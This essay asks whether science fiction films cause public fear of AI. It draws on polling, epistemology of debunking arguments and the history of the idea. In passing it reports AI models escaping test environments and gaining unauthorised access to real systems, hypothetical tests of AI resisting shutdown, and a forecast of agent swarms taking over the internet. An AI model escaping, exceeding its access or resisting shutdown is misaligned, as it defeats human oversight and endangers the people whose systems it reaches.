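YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals worried about human extinction from AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among American conservatives, the share barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

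The split between the parties is recent, and its size depends on the question. In the Civiqs poll of 2025, 66% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans did not trust AI to be safe. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, based on a survey from June of that year, found nearly equal shares of the two parties more concerned than excited, at 51% and 50%. Republicans had been the more concerned party from 2021 until then. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from late September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

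Politicians are a likely cause. President Trump opposed slowing AI down and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. People may also differ in whom they believe. The consultancy Engagious (2026) tested the message that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

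### September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies, and wrote on X that they were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan.

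Four days later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Altman and Musk quickly agreed that development should slow. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, wrote that the safety debate "broke into the public consciousness" that week.

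The *Politico* poll began the next day. Public First, a London firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Seventy percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Trump voters. The two groups were equally likely to think it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. About half of all respondents thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

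CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 18 September in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. They were hopeful about AI's contribution to science and worried about jobs. Three weeks later, in the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

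Without earlier answers to the same questions, the *Politico* and CBS polls can't show whether the events of that month frightened the public. Where earlier answers exist, the evidence is mixed. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. That increase came before Coxon, Amodei and the escaped models, and in September the share was 53%. In Britain, however, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found more worry after the week's warnings. Perhaps the warnings changed what people thought about humanity's distant future more than what they expected from AI in their own lives.

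### What an old film can't explain

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *The Terminator* can't by itself explain that rise, because the film hadn't changed and Americans had already had 38 years to see it by 2022.

Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction in 2023 and 17 points apart three years later. If films had caused this gap, liberals would have had to watch far more of them than conservatives did in those years, and there is no sign that they did. Trust in the people giving the warnings explains the gap better.

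I would expect defenders of the claim to accept all this and point out that it concerns only the *change* in fear.

In 2021, before most Americans had used a chatbot, 37% were already more concerned than excited about AI. That is most of the 52% who were in 2026. Among conservatives, worry about extinction was no higher in 2026 than in 2023, so there was no rise for recent events to explain. Decades of films could have produced the concern that existed by 2021, though probably not all of it, since Pew reports that job loss was already one of the main reasons for concern that year. We can't tell how much came from films by looking at when concern later rose.

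### A template that the news activates

A better reply is that films also contributed to the rise in fear. On this view, fiction gave people a ready-made story in which machines escape control and turn on their makers. The story had little effect while AI was a distant prospect. When the news began to report chatbots that could hold a conversation, and later agents that broke into other companies' computers, people recognised the story and expected real events to end the same way. The blogger djhdcj suggested something like this in *Skynet on the Brain*.

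Fear of AI can rise just after news events even if fiction is responsible for much of the rise. Suppose an alarming news report makes 5% of people newly afraid if they have never come across a story about a machine revolt, and 15% if they have. Nearly everyone knows such a story, so polls would show a rise of about 15 points just after the report. Someone who looked only at the timing would attribute the whole rise to the news, but about 10 of the 15 points would depend on fiction.

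Some evidence supports this. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, people who saw pictures of film villains showed the lowest support for AI only when they also read an alarming sentence. One person in the Civiqs poll wrote that AI was already trying to remove the limits humans put on it, then added, "Terminator did not end well for the humans." The comment fits the template reply because it makes a claim about current events and then takes its ending from a film.

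But the reply also changes the original claim. People who react more strongly to a real break-in because they have seen *The Terminator* are not simply repeating its plot. The figures of 5 and 15 are also invented, and if the true ones were 14 and 15, the template would exist but have little effect.

If the template reply is right, concern should have risen fastest among people who grew up on the films. Pew's figures by age allow a rough test. Those aged 50 to 64 in 2023 were between about 11 and 25 when *The Terminator* came out. Their concern rose by 16 points between 2022 and 2023, compared with 13 points among adults under 30, who were born after both of the early films. The difference fits the template reply, but it is small enough to be chance, and concern also rose by 16 points among people over 65.

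Later polling fits the reply badly. By 2026, the generation that grew up with *The Terminator* was the least concerned of the four age groups, at 47%, and adults under 30 had overtaken it. But young people may know the story from sequels and jokes, and Pew asked about AI in daily life, not extinction. A question about extinction, with results broken down by age and by whether people had seen the films, would be a much better test.

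Researchers could also look at which details people add to the news. Amodei warned about swarms of agents and a network of hijacked computers, and his warning did not depend on the agents being conscious or hating anyone. If people who have just read about it describe machines that wake up and decide to exterminate us, they are getting those details from somewhere else, and films are the obvious candidate. People who talk instead about agents, hacking and careless companies are probably relying on the news. Civiqs found people who feared that AI would become sentient, which supports the idea that films supply the template, but it collected those answers a year before the break-ins.

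An experiment could separate the two explanations more cleanly by varying the news. Some participants would read about AI agents escaping from a test, which resembles a famous plot. Others would read about an equally serious and well-documented failure that doesn't, such as an AI system quietly corrupting hospital records across a country. If fear depends on resemblance to a famous plot, the escape should frighten people more, especially those who know the films well. If it depends on how serious the event is, the two reports should frighten people about equally.

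The template reply is weakest at explaining the split between the parties. Conservatives also know the story of *The Terminator*, and they could read about the same break-ins, yet their worry stayed at about 45% while liberals' rose to 61%. Someone defending the reply would have to add that conservatives distrusted the warnings or followed a president who dismissed them. That is plausible, but it would mean that trust and politics explain the difference, rather than the template. The template also explains little about why expectations of job losses have risen, since that rise doesn't depend on stories like *The Terminator*.

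### Responding to the news is not the same as being right

Even if the rise in fear came entirely from the news, the fear could be mistaken. People who watch a lot of crime reporting may become more afraid of crime even while it is falling. News editors choose what to cover, and an alarming resignation makes a better story than a week without incident. Some also borrow from fiction. Cave and colleagues note that British tabloids often put the Terminator next to quite harmless stories about AI.

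The events of September also differed in the kind of evidence they gave people. AI systems carried out the break-ins, which were direct evidence of what such systems can do when safeguards fail. Coxon's resignation was testimony from someone who had worked at both companies, and its value depends on his judgement and what he had seen, not on the 100 million people his posts reached. Amodei's six to twelve months was a forecast, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that the essay served Anthropic's commercial interests. Someone who became more afraid after reading about all three may have had good or bad reasons, depending on which of them was persuasive and how carefully the person had read.

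## Whether the cause of a belief bears on its truth

The evidence so far suggests that science fiction has caused some of the public's fear of AI, but probably not much of it. Even if nobody would fear AI without Hollywood, we would need a separate argument for ignoring the fear, because it isn't obvious that the cause of a belief has any bearing on whether the belief is true. People who blame films usually assume that we could ignore the fear if they were right.

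### The genetic fallacy

The fact that Nazi Germany restricted smoking is a bad argument against smoking bans. We have overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and we would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed. The example comes from *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. The post credits the name "genetic fallacy" to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel.

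In 1934, Cohen and Nagel used the term "genetic fallacy" for a narrower mistake than people usually mean by it now. According to Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, the term originally meant confusing the history of a scientific theory with its logical structure. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, traces the standard vocabulary for separating the two to Hans Reichenbach's work of 1938. The "context of discovery" is how someone came to think of an idea, and the "context of justification" is what supports it.

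The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream is no reason to believe or doubt that benzene has this structure, because the evidence for it comes from chemistry. Similarly, someone who first thought of AI escaping human control while watching *The Terminator* has an idea that still needs to be tested against evidence.

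C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to a closely related mistake, which is to assume that opponents are wrong and then explain how they came to be so silly. In his essay of that name, collected in *God in the Dock*, he invents a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver realises that he need never refute anyone again. Lewis was thinking of Freudians who put people's opinions down to a mother complex, and Marxists who put them down to class interest.

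Lewis asks us to imagine that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. If you suspect wishful thinking, you have to work through the sum yourself. Examining his psychology won't settle the question, because some of the things people wish for are true. His wishes may explain an error in his arithmetic, but they don't matter if the arithmetic is right.

The remark that people who fear AI have seen *The Terminator* too many times is Bulverism if the speaker offers it as a reason to think AI is safe. The speaker assumes the fear is mistaken and explains how someone could have made the mistake. The explanation can't help show that AI is safe, though it may be interesting once somebody has shown that.

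However, Lewis's rule that you must prove a man wrong before you explain why he is wrong is too strict. It works for his example of a bank balance because anyone can redo the sum, but nobody can yet check predictions about the long-term behaviour of AI systems that don't exist. If you couldn't see Lewis's accounts and learned that he had drunk a bottle of whisky before adding them up, you would be right to trust his total less, though you wouldn't know that it was wrong.

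Lewis partly allows for this. Later in the essay he distinguishes the reasons for a belief, such as the steps of an argument, from causes that are not reasons, and says that a belief we can explain entirely by such causes is worthless. A fear that came only from a film might be worthless by this standard, although it could still happen to be correct.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Suppose you ask a stranger in an unfamiliar town whether the last bus has gone. He says it has, so you start walking. Then a friend tells you that the man was a visitor who knew nothing about the buses and was guessing. You no longer have any reason to think the bus has gone, so you should be less confident that it has, even though all you have learned is where your belief came from.

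Some causes of a belief are also good grounds for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because you remember that the baby is named Owen. The memory causes the belief and also supports it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. So "you only believe that because of X" counts against a belief only if X is a poor guide to the truth.

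Klement argues that it is much easier to support a belief by its origin than to refute it that way. If you saw a cat on a mat from two metres away in daylight, there almost certainly is one. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, has about an even chance of being right. You could conclude that a belief is false from its source only if that source were wrong more often than right. Klement calls such sources anti-reliable and thinks they are rare. One of his examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe.

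An astrologer's very detailed prediction about someone's life is probably false, because so many details would all have to come true. Film plots are improbable for much the same reason. It is extremely unlikely that a military network called Skynet will wake up, start a nuclear war and send a cyborg back in time to kill its enemy's mother. But the more general belief that people could lose control of powerful AI includes none of these details, so their improbability isn't evidence against it.

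Philosophers of religion have similarly debated whether psychological explanations of belief in God discredit that belief. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, Jong and Visala consider whether such arguments would be stronger if they assumed that the process producing the belief tracks falsehood or deceives us. The equivalent claim about AI would be that writers are more likely to tell stories about dangerous machines if the machines are going to be safe. People who blame films for fears of AI rarely claim this, and usually say that writers would have told the stories whether or not the machines were going to be dangerous.

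We often don't remember where a belief came from. Klement, writing in 2002, was sure that the 2004 Olympics would be in Athens but couldn't recall how he knew. He reasoned that he seldom picks up beliefs at random, so he had probably read it in a newspaper or heard it somewhere reliable, and it was probably true. He was right. The same reasoning is riskier for beliefs about AI, because a half-remembered "fact" about it could easily have come from a film.

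The origin of a belief also matters when someone uses the belief as evidence. Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and someone might reason that so many people probably wouldn't be worried unless the threat were real. Klement uses the term "self-referential abduction" for concluding that a belief is true on the grounds that its truth best explains why people hold it.

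A rival explanation is a fair reply to the argument that public worry is evidence of danger. If films explain the worry just as well as real danger does, the worry is no longer a reason to believe in the danger. Klement points out that such a reply can look exactly like the genetic fallacy without committing it, provided that the person making it does not go on to conclude that the danger is unreal. The reply defeats only one argument for the danger.

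### What a debunking argument can establish

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, examines the general form of argument that people who blame films are relying on. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Causal premise: some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. Epistemic premise: that process is off-track, meaning that it would have produced the same belief whether or not the belief was true.
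3. Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

For AI, the process is watching films and the belief is that AI is dangerous. We will assume for now that films are off-track, because whether they are depends partly on the history of the stories.

Kahane discusses attempts to use evolution to discredit moral beliefs, such as the belief that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. These arguments presuppose objective moral facts, Kahane observes, since a process can't miss a truth that doesn't exist. An argument that discredits fears of AI by tracing them to science fiction doesn't face this difficulty, because AI either will or won't escape human control, whatever anyone feels about it.

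Kahane also warns that an argument aimed at a few moral beliefs may be hard to confine to them. An evolutionary explanation that discredits the beliefs a philosopher dislikes may also discredit the ones the philosopher prefers. An argument about films can spread similarly. In 1983, a viewer whose only reason to fear nuclear war was *The Day After* had no better grounds than someone who fears AI only because of *The Terminator*. An argument that discredits the second person's fear also discredits the first's, even though nuclear warheads existed. So a debunking argument can be sound even when the danger is real.

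The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways a belief can lose its support. Suppose an object looks red to you, and you conclude that it is red. If you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you have an undercutting defeater. A white object would look red in that light too, so you can't tell its colour from how it looks, though it might still be red. If a trustworthy person who has seen it in daylight tells you that it's white, you have a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that your belief is false.

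Kahane's argument is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it challenges the grounds for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Rebutting the fear of AI would require evidence about AI, such as proof that a safeguard works or a good reason to think that machines can't acquire the abilities people are worried about. The strength of that evidence wouldn't depend on whether films like *The Terminator* had caused the fear.

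The conclusion follows only if the causal premise also means that the process is the whole explanation for the belief, or at least that nothing else would justify it. A person can believe that the Earth goes round the Sun partly because of a cartoon she saw at age five, and still be fully justified because she later studied astronomy.

### Alarm as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much difference an undercutting defeater makes. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before you know anything about public opinion, you put the chance that AI poses a serious danger at 10%. Then out of 1,000 possible worlds that fit what you know, AI is dangerous in 100 and safe in 900.

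Suppose the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds. Suppose also that public alarm is twice as likely when the danger is real, arising in 60% of the dangerous worlds and 30% of the safe ones. The public is then alarmed in 60 dangerous worlds and 270 safe ones, so learning of the alarm raises the chance of danger from 10% to 60 out of 330, or about 18%. The alarm is modest evidence, as we would expect if the public sometimes notices real dangers but also worries about imaginary ones.

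Now suppose that fiction would have produced the alarm whether or not AI was dangerous, so that it arises in 60% of both the dangerous and the safe worlds. There are then 60 dangerous worlds and 540 safe ones with alarm, so the chance of danger is still 10%.

Next, suppose you find separate evidence, such as a series of careful tests in which AI systems resist being switched off. You would find such evidence in 50% of the dangerous worlds and 10% of the safe ones, so it is five times as likely if the danger is real.

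| What you have learned | Dangerous worlds left | Safe worlds left | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Alarm, twice as likely under danger | 60 | 270 | 18% |
| Alarm that fiction produces either way | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| Fiction-driven alarm and the separate evidence | 30 | 54 | 36% |
| Informative alarm and the separate evidence | 30 | 27 | 53% |

The calculation is shorter in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. The odds that AI is dangerous start at 1 to 9. If the alarm is informative, and twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't, it doubles the odds to 2 to 9. Separate evidence that is five times as likely if AI is dangerous then raises them to 10 to 9, which is 53%. If fiction produced the alarm, the odds stay at 1 to 9 until the separate evidence raises them to 5 to 9, which is 36%. The separate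 evidence multiplies the odds by five in both cases, so learning that films caused the alarm doesn't weaken that evidence.

Someone who raised their estimate from 10% to 18% because of the public's alarm should therefore return to 10% if they learn that fiction caused it. People who blame films can fairly ask for that change, but the influence of films alone can't justify an estimate below 10%, such as Jensen Huang's 0%. For alarm to push the estimate below 10%, it would have to be more likely in safe worlds than in dangerous ones. If it arose in 30% of the dangerous worlds and 60% of the safe ones, the chance of danger would fall to about 5%, but it's hard to see why the public would be calmer when the danger was real.

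Fiction might also be only part of the explanation. Suppose that in half of the worlds of each kind, films alone are enough to alarm the public. In the other half, alarm depends on events and arises, as before, in 60% of the dangerous worlds and 30% of the safe ones. Alarm then occurs in 80 of the 100 dangerous worlds and 585 of the 900 safe ones, so the chance of danger given alarm is 12%. In this example, fiction removes most, but not all, of the alarm's value as evidence.

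The example assumes that the films did not influence the separate evidence. If the researchers who ran the tests had exaggerated their results because they had seen the same films, the evidence would favor danger by less than five to one. A critic would have to show that the researchers did this, and knowing where the public's fear came from would not be enough.

### Do irrelevant influences undermine a belief?

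Nearly every belief has some cause that has nothing to do with its truth, so debunking arguments are very easy to produce. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the Cohen who helped name the genetic fallacy) chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and those that are true because of how the world is. Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he probably wouldn't have if he had gone to Harvard.

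White doubts that a discovery like this undermines a belief by itself. On his view, Cohen should worry that many equally capable philosophers disagree with him, and the discovery about Oxford only draws attention to that disagreement. Suppose Joan saw *The Terminator* at fourteen and has believed ever since that AI will probably turn on us. If White is right, she should worry that sensible, well-informed people think she's mistaken, but getting the idea from a film gives her no further reason to doubt it.

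But suppose everyone has seen the film and agrees with Joan. Nobody disagrees with her, yet the film still seems like a reason for doubt. White considers a similar version of Cohen's case, in which Harvard has no graduate students but would have taught them to reject the distinction if it had any. White accepts that Cohen should still be worried, and suggests that the worry is about disagreement with these imaginary students.

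Vavova (2016) offers a better explanation in *Irrelevant Influences*, that Cohen may not have formed his actual belief in a reliable way. If a dictator had brainwashed an entire country, the lack of dissent would give no one there a reason to trust their beliefs. Nearly everyone has grown up around the same films and jokes about AI. If those have misled us, they may have misled all of us at once, leaving no disagreement to reveal the error.

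White also doubts that such worries can be limited to beliefs like Joan's. If she may keep a belief only when she has independent proof that she formed it well, the same must apply to beliefs based on her eyesight, memory and reasoning. She can't check all of these without relying on some of them. White concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to trust their own reasoning without outside confirmation, since otherwise they could believe almost nothing.

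Vavova avoids this with a weaker principle, on which you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are *mistaken*. You don't need independent reason to think you are right in order to keep it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments that led you to it.

Vavova illustrates the principle with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video and then read some data about whether pets help chronically ill old people. The data seem to show overwhelmingly that they do, so you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the researchers email you to say that the video contained hidden cues for half of the participants, and that everyone who saw them read the data as the researchers had intended. They can't tell you which half you were in.

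You can't reasonably reply that because pets do help and you believe they do, you were in the other half. That would use the belief as evidence of its own reliability. The researcher who sent the email could also have been primed, but she doesn't need to worry about it, because she has no evidence that it happened, whereas you have evidence of a 50% chance that it happened to you.

Joan is in your position if the film is her only evidence that AI is dangerous. She can't say that AI really is dangerous and that she was lucky to learn it from a film. She also has independent reason to expect errors from films, since the experiment with historical films showed how easily viewers pick up false claims from them. By Vavova's principle, she should be less confident in her belief.

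A stranger who says he is worried about AI is a different case. Telling him that films *might* have influenced him gives him no more reason for doubt than the researcher has. He needs evidence that they probably did. Vavova notes that even a 30% chance of having been primed would be some reason to worry about the belief, though less than a 70% chance. The Chapman survey suggests that heavy viewing accounts for only a small part of the public's fear. If that were all he had to go on, he should be slightly less sure of his belief but would have no reason to abandon it.

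People may know that something has influenced them without knowing what it did, and so not know which way to correct for it. Vavova's principle therefore asks them to revise only as far as they can. *The Day After Tomorrow* seems to have made British viewers worry more about the danger it showed but think it less likely. If a film about murderous robots has the same effect, correcting for it would mean worrying less but raising the estimate of the danger.

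### Beliefs with several causes

Few people are in exactly Joan's position. Most have seen some films, read some news, used a chatbot and talked to their friends, and they couldn't say how much each contributed to their beliefs about AI.

Suppose someone who has watched science fiction films thinks there is a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe. If she would have reached the same estimate from the same news and arguments without ever seeing such a film, the films give her no reason to revise her belief, even if they helped to cause it. If she would otherwise have said 20%, the debunking argument applies to the extra ten points, and she should give them up unless she can find another reason for them. In practice nobody can measure this difference, but people can try to list their reasons without mentioning a story.

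Having good reasons for a belief isn't quite enough, because a person may not base the belief on them. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, imagines a juror who has followed a trial and has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty. She ignores the evidence and decides he is guilty because a coin came up heads. Her belief is true and she has good reasons for it, but those reasons aren't why she holds it. Likewise, someone could have read the serious research on AI but fear AI only because of a nightmare about Skynet.

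We can criticise the juror without concluding anything about the defendant. The evidence against him is as strong as it was before she tossed the coin, and a court would be wrong to acquit him because of the coin. Similarly, a critic might show that a frightened person formed her belief badly, but a government deciding what to do about AI should still look at the research she ignored.

The "template" suggestion, that fiction makes people react more strongly to alarming news, is harder to assess. If stories do make people more afraid when they read about escaped AI agents, whether the extra fear is a mistake depends on how serious the escape was, which we can find out only by examining it. The same stories that make people overreact to a trivial escape would help them notice a serious one that others miss, much as a person who has read a novel about a house fire may be quicker to recognise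 the smell of smoke.

### The film first and the arguments later

Joan's brother Martin saw *The Terminator* with her. Twenty-five years later, he reads several books about whether people could control a machine more capable than they are, and finds the case for concern persuasive. He would not have read them if he hadn't seen the film.

The film is a cause of Martin's belief, but that doesn't discredit it. If a television drama made someone want to become a doctor, her patients have no reason to discount her diagnoses, because those depend on what she learned at medical school. Likewise, if Martin now holds his belief because of the arguments, anyone who wants to change his mind has to answer them.

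But the film may have biased Martin as well as making him curious. The participants in Vavova's imaginary experiment also had real data, and the hidden cues changed how they read it. Martin may have found weak arguments convincing because they led to a conclusion he already found vivid. He may also have chosen only books by people who share his fear. He can't rule out this bias by remembering how convincing the arguments were, since they would have seemed convincing with or without it.

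Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, uses the term "gray cases" for situations like this, where learning about a suspicious influence on a belief gives a person cause for concern but doesn't justify giving the belief up. It can still give him a practical reason to act, and for Martin the obvious step is to check his reasoning. He could read the best critics of the books that persuaded him. He could write out the main argument without any of the details he knows from films, such as a machine that becomes conscious or hates its makers, and see whether it still works. He could also ask himself what evidence would make him less worried, and whether such evidence ever has.

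If the argument holds up, Martin can stop worrying about the film. If it depends on a machine that hates its makers, he has found a specific error by examining the argument, much as Lewis recommended for the bank balance.

### Nothing but the film

Joan confidently believes that AI will turn on us. She has read no books about AI, and as far as she can tell, her only reason for this belief is *The Terminator*. She accepts that the film would have had the same plot whether or not AI was going to be dangerous. The debunking argument therefore works against her, and she should give up her confident belief.

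However, stories sometimes contain reasoning that a viewer or reader can check. Susan Calvin's reasoning about the falling weight in Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" doesn't depend on whether the robot exists, just as a correct proof in a novel is still a proof. If Joan had taken an argument like that from a film and thought it through herself, she would have more than the film to support her belief. But she would still need evidence about real machines to know whether the argument applied to them.

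Without anything of that kind, Joan should believe whatever the rest of her knowledge supports. For someone who knows almost nothing about AI, that may mean having no definite opinion. She shouldn't conclude that AI is safe, because she has no evidence for that either. If her starting estimate were about 10%, as in the example, she would still have good reason to be concerned, since few people would board an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing.

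Joan could also ask someone who has studied the question. Most people's beliefs about vaccines, bridges and the age of the universe rest on what others have told them, and those beliefs are no worse for that if the others know the subject. Joan's new belief about AI would be only as good as her informant's reasons, so she would be wise to ask for them.

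## Where the stories about dangerous machines came from

The argument against Joan's belief depended on the assumption that *The Terminator* would have had the same plot whether or not AI was going to be dangerous. Nobody in 1984 could observe a superintelligent machine, so the facts could have influenced the plot only indirectly, through people who had thought carefully about such machines. Whether the facts did influence it in this way is a historical question.

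### Stories have to be good stories

One of the clearest arguments against trusting films comes from a writer who thinks AI could kill everyone. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002), a philosopher then at Oxford, supposed that our sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from television, films and novels. If so, we probably overestimate how likely the futures that make good stories are. He called this "good-story bias". His example was humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successors. This may be much more likely than human heroes driving back an invasion of robot warriors, but it seems far-fetched because it wouldn't be much fun to watch and few people have seen it on screen.

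Correcting for this bias means assigning less probability to exciting futures and more to dull ones. Bostrom thought this might even raise the estimated risk of an existential disaster from all causes, which he put at no less than 25%. In one disaster on his list, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. This would be hard to sell as a film because there is no villain and nobody gets to fight back.

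However, good-story bias should also make us underrate the dullest future, in which AI works roughly as intended. Bostrom's example compares one disaster with another, so it doesn't settle whether a filmgoer who corrects for the bias should end up more worried or less. The correction has a clearer effect on beliefs about who would win a conflict with machines. Heroes usually win because audiences like them to, and someone who has absorbed that convention will be too confident that humans could beat a hostile AI.

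In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, objected to using stories as evidence at all. He complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. A novelist has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can say "I don't know" and spread their confidence over many. To show what a story written like a forecast would look like, Yudkowsky wrote a scene whose hero has a 30% probability of carrying a titanium sword and a 20% probability of carrying an iron crowbar.

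If a plot has twenty details, and each independently has an even chance of coming true, the chance that all of them come true is about one in a million. Someone who starts by debating whether AI will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has therefore skipped most of the reasoning. They first need grounds for considering that possibility rather than any of the countless others.

Yudkowsky thought that viewers treat films as precedents, as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen here. He didn't think they take films for prophecies, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. He had treated fiction as precedent himself. In an argument about whether brain implants would make people more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had implants and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly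 that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then remembered that the character didn't exist.

The mistake of reasoning from films can also make people feel safe. For example, someone might dismiss the danger of AI because time-travelling cyborgs are ridiculous. Yudkowsky remarked that someone could deliberately corrupt the debate by making everyone start with a refutation of *The Terminator*.

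### Butler, Turing and Good

Bostrom and Yudkowsky give good reasons to think that drama shapes these stories. But scientific ideas have shaped them too, since well before computers existed.

In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by a young English sheep farmer named Samuel Butler. Butler applied Darwin's theory to technology. He argued that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that humans were breeding them. He predicted that we would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to us. He ended, at least half in jest, by calling for every machine to be destroyed. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has destroyed most of its machines after a scholar won people over with much the same argument.

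Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited that novel in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He argued that machines able to learn would soon outstrip us, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. In a BBC talk the same year, he considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Terminator*, in which the operators try something similar and fail, came out 33 years later.

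I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, took the argument further in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

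Good also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), as did the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. In the novel Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film, HAL's electronic brain depends on a discovery by "Minsky and Good". So a biological theory inspired a satire, a computer scientist cited that satire in a serious lecture, and his colleague Good advised the makers of a famous film about a murderous computer.

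This history shows that some of the stories drew on serious arguments, but not that the stories were accurate. Turing and Good had never seen an intelligent machine, and if their reasoning was wrong, the films repeated the error. Filmmakers also choose which arguments to use. Good's paper is mostly hopeful and opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Even if Good had assured Kubrick that such machines would be perfectly safe, Kubrick might well have wanted a murderous computer in his film. Other stories did not come from computer science at all. The golem and *Frankenstein* are older than computers, and *R.U.R.* is largely about labour.

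The off-track premise therefore looks about right for *whether* the machine turns on people, since writers had strong reasons to choose that plot whatever the experts thought. It looks weaker for *how* and *why* the machine turns on them, because the better writers borrowed those ideas from people who had studied the question.

### *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager hunting for unreleased computer games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David on its opening weekend. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was "much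 worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

The film was right about break-ins because its screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation. Ware had been warning since 1967 that outsiders could get into computers connected to a network, and his warning reached the president through the film.

Reagan could not have known from watching the film which parts of the plot came from an engineer and which the writers had invented. If he had believed it without checking, he would have been in Joan's position. His worry became reasonable when he asked someone who could check. An adviser who told him that he watched too many films would have been right that his evidence was weak, but the computers would still have been open to attack.

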